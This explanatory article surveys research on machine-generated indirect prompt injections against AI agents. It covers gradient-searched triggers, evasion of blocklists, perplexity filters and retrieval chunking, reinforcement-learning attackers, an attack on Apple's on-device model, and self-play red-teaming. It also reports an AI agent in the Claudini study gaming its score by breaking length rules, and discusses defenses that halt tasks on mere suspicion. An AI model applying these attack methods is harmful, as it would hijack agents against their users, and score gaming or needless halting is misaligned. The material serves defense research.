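# Automatically generated indirect prompt injections and what they mean for defenses

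## What is an indirect prompt injection, and why generate one by machine?

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in third-party content, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, that an AI system reads while doing a task for its user. The attacker wants the system to carry out the instruction instead of the user's request or alongside it. People write most known injections by hand and improve them by trial and error. Since 2024 researchers have also produced injections with automated search, and their results affect how much to trust a defense tested only on handwritten ones.

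Suppose an assistant has access to a user's mailbox and files, and the user asks it to summarize the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward a certain file to an outside address. If the assistant sends the file, the injection has worked. The stranger needed only the user's email address, not a password or access to the assistant.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

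The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The developer supplies standing instructions, the user types a request, and software adds whatever the assistant has fetched. A chat template, a format particular to each model, then joins these parts into a single sequence (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). Markers show where the user's words end and a fetched email begins, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the two apart, so the stranger's sentence goes through the same computation as the user's request.

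A model that only writes text can do limited harm this way. An agent can do more because it is a language model with tools, which it uses in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a request to open the inbox. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there until it stops calling tools. In the email example, the first call brings in the messages, including the stranger's sentence. Every later step depends on a sequence that contains that sentence, and one of those steps could be a call that sends a file.

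Prompt injection was named before agents of this kind were common. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that a sentence placed inside a text for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the translation and print something else. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and careless code runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but wrote in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the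 next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions, so a complete fix may never come. Training a model to prioritize the user's instructions makes an attack less likely to work, but does not create that distinction.

In Goodside's example, the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. It argued that anyone who can write to the outside material a system retrieves can get instructions to the model, and it demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat assistant. The likely targets it listed included assistants that read email, access personal data and send messages. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, worked through an email assistant much like the one above and emphasized the risk that comes from its tools. Tricking a translation program into talking like a pirate is harmless,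 but an assistant that can forward mail can be tricked into leaking the user's email.

Commercial products have had this weakness. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an injected email that led the Superhuman AI assistant to submit content from dozens of other messages to an attacker's online form, when it had been asked only to summarize recent mail. The company has since fixed the flaw. Criminals are trying the method too. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that carried a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant summarizing the inbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was, so the case shows that attackers have tried the method but not how often it succeeds.

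### Payload and trigger

*Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) splits an injection into two parts. The payload states what the attacker wants done, in this case forwarding the file. The trigger is the text around the payload that makes the model treat it as an instruction rather than as data. If the trigger is weak or missing, the assistant may correctly summarize the message, mentioning only that a stranger has asked for a file.

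The split between trigger and payload matters because attackers can reuse a trigger. A template attack is a handwritten trigger with a slot for the payload, so an attacker can use the same template to request a file or a bank transfer. Pasquini and colleagues found that handwritten triggers typically open with a visual break, such as blank lines or a row of symbols, followed by a plain-language instruction to abandon the current task. *Neural Exec* replaced such wording with triggers found by gradient search.

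### Blocking the attack and finishing the task

Injection is easily confused with jailbreaking, in which someone, normally the user, tries to get a model to produce content that its developer has prohibited. A jailbreak request is itself harmful, so the model can refuse it and no innocent person loses anything. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that refusal does not solve the problem of injection. The person who asked for the email summary wants something harmless, and the hostile sentence is in the messages that the assistant has to read to write it. The assistant has to disregard that sentence and still use the rest.

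The attacker's goal also differs. Automated jailbreaks usually push a model toward general compliance, for instance by getting it to open its reply with an agreeable phrase. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, point out that an injection must trigger a specific tool call with the right details. If an assistant agrees to forward the file but sends it to the wrong address, the attack has failed.

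Researchers therefore have to measure two things at once, and they usually do so with AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It has 97 user tasks in four domains: office work (email, calendar and files), team chat on Slack, travel booking, and banking. The first release also had 27 injection tasks, each describing an attacker's goal. Pairing every user task with every injection task in its domain gave 629 test cases, and Chen and colleagues count 949 in the current full set. In each case, the injection is placed where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. After the agent has finished, one program checks whether it completed the user's task and another checks whether it carried out the injected one. Debenedetti and colleagues used programs instead of a language model as judge because an injection that fools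 the agent might also fool the judge.

Researchers measure attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the injected task, and utility, which is the share of user tasks it completes. They measure utility both with and without an attack. As an invented example, suppose a tester runs three versions of the email assistant ten times each, with the stranger's message in the inbox and one attempt per run.

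| Outcome of the run | No defense | Halts on suspicion | Ignores the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary written, file not sent | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Summary written, file sent | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| No summary, file sent | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No summary, file not sent | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Attack success rate | 5/10 = 50% | 0/10 = 0% | 1/10 = 10% |
| Utility under attack | 7/10 = 70% | 1/10 = 10% | 9/10 = 90% |

The assistant that halts has the best attack success rate of the three, but an assistant that was switched off would also score zero. Utility alone is misleading too, because it can hide successful attacks. The undefended assistant writes the summary in seven runs out of ten, but in three of those seven it also sends the file, and the user gets what they asked for and notices nothing. (Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack more strictly, as completing the user's task without adversarial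 side effects, which gives the undefended assistant a score of 40%.) Runs on a clean mailbox would add a third figure, how often the halting assistant stops when nobody is attacking.

Debenedetti et al. tested a real version of the halting assistant. They attached a detector to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had it abort the run whenever it flagged a tool's output. Against a handwritten template, with one attempt per case, the attack success rate fell to 8%. But utility under attack also fell, from 50% without the detector to 21%, and the detector raised many false alarms. Training can produce the same fault inside the model. He et al. warn that an agent can learn to abort or refuse whenever its data looks suspicious if its only feedback is a single score for success or failure.

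An attack success rate also means little without the number of attempts. If an injection succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries fourteen times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Willison similarly argued in 2023 that when a filter stops 95% of attacks, attackers look for the other 5%.

### What the attacker can see and change

How thoroughly an attacker can search for a working injection depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access, such as anyone who downloads an open-weight model, has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a change to the input would alter the probability of a given output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who also receive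 the model's probabilities for each token from those who see only the finished output. The stranger in the email example may see less than either, perhaps only whether the file arrives.

An attacker's knowledge of the situation is separate from their access to the model. Hofer and colleagues contrast an attacker who knows the user's exact request and the mailbox's contents with one who knows only that the target is an email assistant. The less informed attacker needs an injection that works across many requests.

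Tests of defenses also differ in whether the attack is static or adaptive. A static attack uses an injection fixed before anyone tests the defense. Two research communities use "adaptive" differently, and He and colleagues give each meaning its own name, though one attacker can fit both. A defense-adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and designs around it. If the mail provider strips out invisible text, this attacker puts the instruction in visible text, without needing to test anything on the system first. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries an injection, observes what the defended system does, revises the injection and tries again. The stranger could do this by subscribing to the same assistant and sending messages to their own inbox.

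Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker this much because a test should show how strong the defense is, and the result of a test with an uninformed or underfunded attacker depends partly on the attacker's limits. The assumption may seem unfair to the defender, since plenty of real attackers send one crude message and move on, but this reasoning is standard in computer security.

### How little a handwritten test covers

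Many defense tests nonetheless rely on fixed sets of known injections. Pasquini and colleagues show a trigger that is twenty tokens long. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10^89 possible strings of that length. Nearly all of them are gibberish with no effect on the model, so the number alone does not prove danger. But a few templates could represent the rest only if similar strings had similar effects, and often they do not. Nasr and colleagues describe large, unpredictable shifts in model behavior after small changes in wording.

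In the original AgentDojo experiments, an injection's success depended heavily on its wording. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four handwritten templates on GPT-4o, with the same attacker goals and one attempt per case. Three of them succeeded in 4% to 6% of cases and the fourth in 58%. A tester with only the three weaker templates would have thought the model fairly safe. Addressing the model or the user by the wrong name in the fourth template cut its success rate to about 23%, compared with 46% for neutral wording.

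Newer models do much better on these templates. Chen and colleagues ran six of them against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, and none succeeded in more than 2% of cases. The model may have learned to disregard instructions in data, or it may have learned to recognize a style of attack that has been public since 2024. More runs with the same templates would not show which. The distinction has mattered in practice, since Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero.

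Skilled people can write new injections well, and in late 2025 Nasr and colleagues still considered human testers more effective than automated methods. They argued for automation mainly because large-scale human testing is expensive and its quality varies with the people who do it. Defenders also need injections for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to ignore them and finish the user's task. This training requires a broad supply of injections that get past the model's existing safeguards, and He and colleagues observe that writing those by hand does not scale.

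Chen and colleagues report that adding randomly sampled text to an injection almost never makes it work. A test that returns only success or failure gives every failed candidate the same score of zero, so an automated search needs some way to tell which of two failures came closer. An attacker with white-box access can use the model's gradients for this.

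## How does gradient search produce an injection?

To score failed candidates, Pasquini and colleagues started from a description of a perfect trigger. With such a trigger, the model would answer an injected prompt as it would answer the payload alone. Let M(x) be the model's answer to a text x, a the payload, T(a) the payload with the trigger around it, and S(T(a)) the whole prompt, including the user's request and anything else the application has added. The ideal is then:

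M(S(T(a))) ≡ M(a), for every payload a and every prompt S

The ≡ allows for differences in wording, because a model can carry out the same instruction in many ways. The model has to ignore the user's task entirely, and a single trigger has to work for payloads and prompts the attacker has never seen. The name Neural Exec refers to exec, an operating-system call that replaces a running program with another.

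An answer either meets this condition or fails it, so the researchers substituted a probability. They give the model the payload by itself and record its answer. Then they put the payload and trigger into a full prompt and compute how likely the model is to produce that same answer. Suppose the payload asks for a list of famous paintings and sits in a piece of code that the user wants documented. With one trigger, the list might have a probability of one in a billion, and with another, one in a million. Both attacks fail, but the second came closer. The search maximizes the average of this probability over many payloads and prompts:

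E[ P( M(a) | S(T(a)) ) ]

In practice, the program adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, giving the most weight to those at the start. It scores each later token with the correct earlier ones already supplied, whereas in a real attack the model has to produce those itself.

### The search loop

Pasquini and colleagues search for high-scoring triggers with an adapted version of the greedy coordinate gradient algorithm, which Andy Zou and colleagues devised in 2023 for jailbreaking. Their standard trigger has fifteen tokens before the payload and five after it. The search can begin from random tokens, and each round has four steps.

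1. The program draws a batch of prompts and payloads, inserts the current trigger and computes the loss, which is the score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. It then computes the gradient of the loss. For each position in the trigger, the gradient contains one number per vocabulary entry, an estimate of how the loss would change if that entry replaced the current token.
2. At each position, the program picks replacements at random from the entries with the most promising estimates. Each pick gives a candidate trigger. Early candidates change several tokens at once to save time, and later ones change only one.
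3. The program runs the model on every candidate with the same batch and measures the actual loss.
4. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the current trigger.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing one token with another is a much larger change. With twenty positions and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 600,000 possible single-token swaps. The gradient roughly ranks them all at once, and the program tests only a short list. The search stops when the loss no longer falls on a separate set of 100 prompts and payloads, usually after 150 to 250 rounds.

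The researchers also barred the search from using line breaks, unprintable and non-ASCII characters, and the exact markers of the model's chat template, since a real application might well remove them. An attacker who knew that the application removed nothing could drop these restrictions and get a stronger trigger.

### Why one trigger works on many prompts

An injection tuned to a single prompt might depend on a word in that prompt and so fail on other prompts. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections in long documents, therefore tests two kinds of gradient attack, one that fits an injection to a single document and one that produces a reusable string.

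The string is reusable because the search averages the loss across prompts. In an invented example, the current trigger has a loss of 4 on each of three prompts. One candidate lowers the loss to 1 on the first prompt but raises it to 5.5 on the other two, so its average stays at 4. Another lowers the loss to 3.5 on all three. The search keeps the second because its average is lower, although the first does far better on one prompt. Over a couple of hundred rounds, with new prompts and payloads in each batch, the search retains the tokens that help in most settings.

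Variety in the training material therefore matters. Pasquini and colleagues built prompts from interchangeable parts, with about a million possible combinations, covering tasks such as translation, question answering and code documentation. They used about 50,000 instructions as payloads, compared with two to five in earlier work. They removed instructions with very short answers because these would have provided little signal for the search.

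Averaging gradients across prompts is less reliable when different tokens work best for different prompts. *SEAL* (2026), which applies gradient search to attacks through an agent's tools, breaks down the effect of a token swap across several contexts. The average gradient predicts the effect well when the gradients from the separate contexts point in similar directions and the new token is close to the old one in the model's internal representation. When the gradients point in different directions, the loss can rise by more than the average predicts.

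### Getting through document retrieval

An injection on a web page may never reach the model. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits documents into chunks and gives the model only those relevant to the user's question. An embedding model turns the question and each chunk into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the software selects the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. The injection fails if the software splits it between chunks or doesn't select the chunk that contains it.

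Line breaks are a danger here because chunking software tends to cut at them, which is a further reason for the ban on them. To get the chunk selected, the attacker surrounds the injection with ordinary text on a subject that users are likely to ask about. During the search, the program puts the injection at a random position in such text, so the trigger learns to work wherever it lands. But twenty odd tokens and a foreign instruction can change what the passage appears to be about. The researchers therefore added a penalty to each candidate's loss:

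average of d( E(g), E(g with T(a) inserted) )

Here g is the ordinary text, E is the embedding model and d is a distance measure. A candidate that barely changes the passage's apparent meaning gets a small penalty. The program uses the penalty only when it compares finished candidates, so the attacker needs the embedding model's output but not its weights.

With chunks of 500 characters, a common default, the whole injection reached the model in about 80% of runs. The meaning penalty helped most when chunks were small or the software retrieved few of them. Handwritten triggers did worse, mainly because the software split them at their line breaks. So part of the generated triggers' advantage comes from fitting on one line, and an attacker could also write a one-line trigger by hand.

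### Results on four open models

The main experiment, from 2024, left out retrieval and assumed that the injection had already reached the model. Pasquini and colleagues generated one trigger for each of four open-weight models then in wide use: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat3.5. They tested each trigger once on each of 100 prompt-payload pairs that the search had not used, and compared the results with those of twelve handwritten triggers from earlier papers and blog posts.

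The generated triggers had an average attack success rate of 91% and were at least twice as effective as the best handwritten one on every model. On OpenChat3.5, which had resisted the handwritten triggers unusually well, the improvement over the best one was 500%. If retrieval (80%) and execution (91%) were independent, an attack would get from web page to carried-out payload about 73% of the time. The researchers did not measure this combined rate across the test set, but they did show a complete attack on the web search of HuggingChat, a public chat service, using a harmless payload on one author's own page.

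The language model Mixtral-8x7B judged whether each attack had worked, and it counted an attack as successful even if the target also did the user's task. That is reasonable, since a user who gets the requested code documentation with an unrequested list attached has still received the attacker's output. However, the payloads were requests for text, which many different outputs can satisfy, unlike requests for a tool call.

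### What a blocklist can catch

A blocklist rejects text that contains known triggers, but an attacker whose trigger is listed can run the search again with a different random seed and get a new one that the blocklist won't match. Two searches for Mistral-7B that differed only in their seed, which also determined the starting tokens, produced equally effective triggers with 5% of their tokens in common. Listing one trigger therefore gives a defender little protection. A few triggers can't show how many others exist, and Pasquini and colleagues call for further research on that question.

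Filters that look for broader features are more likely to work, because the triggers shared some features. Many contained stray fragments of programming syntax, and several contained near-copies of the target model's template markers, even though the search excluded the exact markers. A filter could treat such fragments as suspicious in an email or a news article, but it would be less useful for a programming assistant, whose normal input is full of them.

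Attackers can use the same patterns. The researchers combined several patterns from gradient search on open models into a new handwritten trigger and tried it on the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, whose gradients they could not see. It succeeded about five times as often as the older templates.

### Optimizing for a fixed response

*Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) appeared in March 2024, the same month as *Neural Exec*, but its search has a different target. The attacker first chooses a response for the model to give, such as a false security warning with a link. The search then looks for an injection that makes this response likely across many user requests and documents. This injection is universal in a narrower sense than a Neural Exec trigger, because it has no slot for a new payload and each new goal requires a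 new search.

Liu and colleagues distinguished three kinds of goal. A static goal is to make the model give the same response every time, a semi-dynamic goal is to make it give a fixed statement and then answer the user, and a dynamic goal is to make it work the attacker's message into an answer on the user's topic. They also added momentum to the greedy coordinate gradient loop, so each round adds the previous round's gradient to the new one. This makes the search more stable when different prompts favor different tokens.

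They trained 150-token injections on five samples and tested them on 1,400, using Llama-2-7B. The average attack success rate was 81% for static goals, 35% for semi-dynamic ones and 34% for dynamic ones, or 50% overall. Three handwritten methods had a 0% success rate for every type of goal. Momentum raised the semi-dynamic rate from 14% to 35% but made little difference for static goals, where the algorithm reached 79% without it. Five samples were not always enough to generalize. On summarization, which was absent from the training samples, the static rate was only 36%, although the semi-dynamic rate of 66% was the highest for any task.

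The researchers then tested the static injections against five defenses, which included paraphrasing the document, breaking its tokens into smaller ones and warning the model to ignore instructions in the data. Success fell by 32%. They next ran an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. The search ran with the defenses in place, so it favored injections that still worked after the defense had processed them. Most of the lost success came back, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. It reports a recovery to 85% of the undefended level and also describes the result as higher than that level. Either way, the first test had made the defenses look stronger than they were.

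Liu and colleagues concede that their attack is vulnerable to perplexity filters, which measure how improbable a text looks to a language model. A string of unrelated tokens scores higher than ordinary prose. They object that such filters take too much computation because they need at least one extra model run, but a small model might reduce that computation enough.

### Gradients, computation and transfer

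Computing the gradient requires the target model's weights, which most attackers of a commercial assistant do not have. This may be one reason gradient methods are a minority in the research. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) counts 37 papers on attacks, of which 14 use optimization and 6 need gradients.

An attacker could instead search on an open model and reuse the trigger on other models, but this often fails. The trigger that Pasquini and colleagues made for OpenChat3.5 from a random start did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the three other open models. When they started the search from a handwritten trigger, the new trigger was slightly weaker on OpenChat3.5 but beat the handwritten triggers by 170% on the other models. It also kept the recognizable structure of the handwritten trigger, which makes it easier to filter.

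Triggers transfer better between closely related models. Developers often fine-tune an open model, which means training it further for their own purpose. A trigger made for Mistral-7B remained more effective than the best handwritten one on all five fine-tuned versions tested. A company that builds on an open model may therefore be exposed to a trigger computed on the original, even if it keeps its own version secret.

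The search also takes many model runs, about 1.3 million to test 256 candidates on five samples in each of a thousand rounds at the settings that Liu and colleagues used. An attacker can reuse a universal trigger without repeating the search, but more computation does not guarantee a good trigger. Hofer and colleagues attribute weak results on agent tool calls to optimization that is unstable with a reasonable amount of computation.

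### A test on Apple's on-device model

Gradient search needs a model's weights, but that requirement did not protect one widely distributed product. *Rotten Apples*, a 2026 account from RSAC, the organization behind the security conference of the same name, describes an attack on the small language model that Apple builds into its operating systems. Apps send text to this model through Apple's software, which filters both input and output. To the researchers' knowledge, neither users nor apps can read the model's weights in plain form.

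The attack combined a Neural Exec trigger with a known method of disguising text so that filters miss it. For each test, the researchers randomly picked a task for the app, an offensive sentence for the model to produce and a Wikipedia paragraph to surround the injection. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials. That rate is for the trigger and the filter bypass together, so the trigger alone may have worked more often.

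RSAC does not explain how the researchers computed a trigger for a model whose weights they apparently could not read, so it is unclear whether the trigger transferred from another model or came from some form of access to Apple's model. RSAC also does not compare the trigger with handwritten ones, which might have worked well too. The attack adds to the 2024 results by succeeding on a commercial product with the vendor's filters running.

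RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* estimates from the number of App Store reviews that 100,000 to more than a million people were using apps vulnerable to the attack. The researchers saw no sign that criminals had used it. They told Apple about the attack in October 2025, and Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 in March 2026.

### Automating the design of the search

The search algorithms have also improved, partly thanks to AI systems. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers had AI agents rewrite the search algorithm instead of writing injections. The main agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of 33 published methods. It then ran about a hundred experiments, each time proposing a new method, programming it, running it under a fixed compute limit and reading the result.

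In the practice task, which was unrelated to injection, the agent's algorithms had to find fifteen tokens that made a model output ten randomly chosen ones. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a low loss normally reflects a better search. The researchers then applied the best algorithm to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama model adversarially trained to resist prompt injection, which the agent had never worked on. The injection had to make the model output one fixed word instead of answering the user's request. The attack succeeded on all 50 test requests, while the best earlier method reached 82%, even after automated tuning of its settings.

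The limit for the 70-billion-parameter model was 10^18 arithmetic operations. Hardware that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 40 minutes, so computation is not much of a barrier for an attacker who has the weights. But forcing one word is much easier than forcing a correct tool call, and *Claudini* does not test agents with tools. Its results still suggest that earlier tests with untuned algorithms underestimated gradient search.

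Most of the improvement came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings. When Claude started with only the basic greedy coordinate gradient algorithm and internet access, its best loss on the practice task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. In a separate run on a jailbreaking task, Claude ran out of real improvements and began gaming the score by trying many random seeds, using longer strings than the rules allowed, and starting from earlier winning strings. These tricks lowered the training loss but did not help on the held-out test. The researchers consider their results a lower bound on what such agents can do. Every attack they report still requires gradients from the target model.

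## How can an attacker learn injections without seeing inside the model?

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can train a second language model to write injections, using only the outcomes of earlier attempts. Reinforcement learning makes this attacker model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The first reward is hard to get because only the exact tool call counts. Nearly every early attempt against a well-defended model therefore scores zero, a problem researchers call reward sparsity.

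### Learning from a group of attempts

Several attack methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm first developed for mathematical reasoning. The attacker model writes a group of injections for the same goal, and the program tests each one on the target. Each gets a reward r, which in the simplest version is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

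advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an injection with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Training then pushes the model strongly toward the wording that worked and slightly away from each of the others.

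If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens most of the time against a strong target. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, fewer than 1% of groups contain a success.

### Ranking the failures

Chen and colleagues designed their method, AutoInject, to get a signal from failures too. The attacker is a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens to follow a handwritten template. After each attempt, GPT-4o-mini reads the attacker's goal, the user's task, the new suffix and the best suffix so far. It reasons about which is likelier to work, then answers 1 for the new suffix or 0 for the old one. The probability of a 1 becomes the comparison score, and the reward is:

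R = 0.7 × (injected task done) + 0.3 × (user's task done) + γ × (comparison score)

The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 halfway through the query budget. An outside attacker often cannot tell whether the user's task got done, so the second term is optional.

In an invented example, eight attempts fail at both tasks, seven with a comparison score of 0.3 and one with 0.7. The advantages are again −0.38 and 2.65, as if the eighth attempt had succeeded, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. This lets training proceed when every attempt fails, but a trivial preference can then steer the group as strongly as a large one. Replacing the 0.7 with 0.31, for instance, would give the same advantages. The preference is also only a guess, since GPT-4o-mini makes it without access to the target's responses. Lowering γ keeps such guesses from outweighing real successes when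 a group contains both.

AutoInject beat the best of six handwritten templates on every target that Chen and colleagues tested:

| Target | AgentDojo cases | Best template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 949 | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 949 | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 949 | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 144 (banking only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 32 | 3.1% | 21.9% |

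AutoInject could make up to 260 attempts on each case, while a template is a single fixed attack, so some of the gap in success rates comes from the extra attempts. Ablations, which remove parts of the method, give an idea of how much. On the banking cases with GPT-5-nano as the target, an untrained attacker model that sampled suffixes and kept the best one succeeded 17.4% of the time. Comparison scores without training gave 19.4%, training without comparison scores gave 25.0%, and the full method gave 36.6%. Learning mattered less on the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, where the untrained model already succeeded 90.5% of the time, against 97.7% for the full method.

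Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, an adversarially trained model, on only 32 of the hardest cases. AutoInject succeeded in seven and the best template in one. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for AutoInject's success rate runs from about 11% to 39%. The test shows that this defense can fail against a black-box attacker, but it gives only a rough idea of how often.

### Does the attack really leave the user's task intact?

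Some agents completed more user tasks under AutoInject's attacks than without them. GPT-5-nano's completion rate rose from 80% to 90%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 75% to 99%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favors injections that let the agent finish the user's task.

A simpler explanation is that the scoring rule gives the agent more chances to complete the user's task under attack than without one. A case counts as useful if the agent also completed the user's task during any successful attack. If no attack succeeded, it counts as useful if the agent completed the task, apparently on any of the attempts. An agent that finishes a task in only 30% of runs has a 97% chance of finishing it at least once in ten, and AutoInject allowed up to 260 attempts.

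Chen and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which they replaced the trained attacker with a program that randomly changed 30% of the best suffix at each step, using the same scoring. Utility on GPT-4.1-nano rose from 39% to 61%, about as much as with AutoInject. Utility above the no-attack level is therefore probably an effect of picking the best of many runs, although the attack may still do little damage to the user's task.

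### Search without training the attacker

An attacker can also have the language model revise injections in a loop without changing the model itself. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, originally a jailbreaking method, develops several variations of each candidate and drops the unpromising branches. Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search that keeps a varied population of candidates. One language model writes new versions and another scores them.

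Chen and colleagues compared these methods on 80 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the target. Greedy coordinate gradient, the white-box method, had the most access to the model but the lowest success rate, at 23.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its jailbreaking objective. Tree search succeeded in 36.6% of cases, evolutionary search in 40.0% and AutoInject in 42.5%. On Gemma3-4B, evolutionary search and AutoInject tied at 35.0%.

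The 2.5-point difference is only two of the 80 cases, so training the attacker made no clear difference on these easy targets. Training did help on GPT-5-nano's banking cases, where AutoInject reached 36.6% and evolutionary search reached 13.9%. However, both methods used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to write injections and had 260 queries, while Nasr and colleagues had used the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 800 queries. The comparison suggests that training helps an attacker who is limited to a small model, but an attacker with a frontier model might do well without it.

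### Training one attacker for many cases

AutoInject normally starts a new search for each case. RL-Hammer and PISmith instead train an attacker on one set of cases and use it on others, so most of the work happens before the attack.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, found that attacks trained with plain GRPO succeeded about 60% of the time against an undefended Llama model but almost never against defended ones. Their method, RL-Hammer, therefore trains against an easy target and a robust one together. An injection that works only on the easy target gets partial reward, and some of the strategies learned this way eventually work on the robust target too. They also removed a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original behavior, because the attacker model needs no skills other than writing injections.

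The researchers tested RL-Hammer mainly on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants. With one injection per case, RL-Hammer succeeded in 98% of cases on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5, while the handwritten prompts never exceeded 3% on either. On AgentDojo, which is harder, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases on GPT-4o. GPT-4o completed only 63% of the attacker's tasks even when the researchers gave them as ordinary user requests, so the ceiling for injections there is well below 100%.

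RL-Hammer's injections are also fluent, so a perplexity filter caught none of them, compared with 85% of those from greedy coordinate gradient. The method's main drawback is the number of queries it needs. The training run used 310 goals, eight injections per goal and 40 passes, or about 99,000 injections for each target model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might notice the queries and ban the account.

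In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) identified a second consequence of sparse rewards. When only a few injections succeed, the attacker model starts producing near-copies of them and stops exploring before it finds anything better. PISmith adds a bonus for variety when the model's output becomes too uniform, with a larger bonus while successes are rare. It also multiplies the advantage of rare successes by up to about five, so that the many failures do not outweigh them.

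Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, the smaller version of the hardened model, the average one-attempt success rate was 5% for plain GRPO, 48% for RL-Hammer and 87% for PISmith across 13 text benchmarks without tool calls. PISmith's rate fell to 9% without the variety bonus and to 57% without the extra weight on successes. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, PISmith succeeded in 24% of cases with one attempt and 38% with ten. More varied training data raised those rates to 52% and 75%, so the lower rates were due more to the attacker's narrow training than to the target's resistance. The test included AgentDojo's office tasks, which the attacker had also trained on.

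### GPT-Red and its precursors

OpenAI has applied the same idea with far more computation. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues had already trained attackers to write indirect injections, and they noted that no single grader could cover everything an attacker might want.

A year later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacker for the agent in the company's Atlas web browser. The attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before submitting it. The simulator's output gave it much more to learn from than a pass-or-fail result. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an injected email made the agent send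 the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used such attacks to train an updated agent, which it released to all Atlas users.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the successor. They started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red learns by self-play, in which attacker and defender models train against each other. For an indirect injection, a round works as follows:

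1. The program chooses a task, a defender model, an attacker's goal and a place for the injection, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It drafts an injection, tries it on the defender and revises it, within a limited number of trial queries.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automated checks reject it, with a reward of zero, if it breaks the rules of the scenario.
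4. The defender encounters the final version partway through the task and carries on from there.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the injection and completes the user's task. Both models then update.

The rules restrict GPT-Red to one tool response or a few unprivileged files. For example, it can rewrite part of a web page, but not the user's instruction files or how the search tool works. The reward also discourages the defender from halting just because it suspects an attack.

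GPT-Red can't directly access the defender's weights, but it often gets more information than an ordinary outsider would. Some trial queries return the defender's full sequence of steps and its token probabilities. A stranger emailing a commercial assistant would usually get neither.

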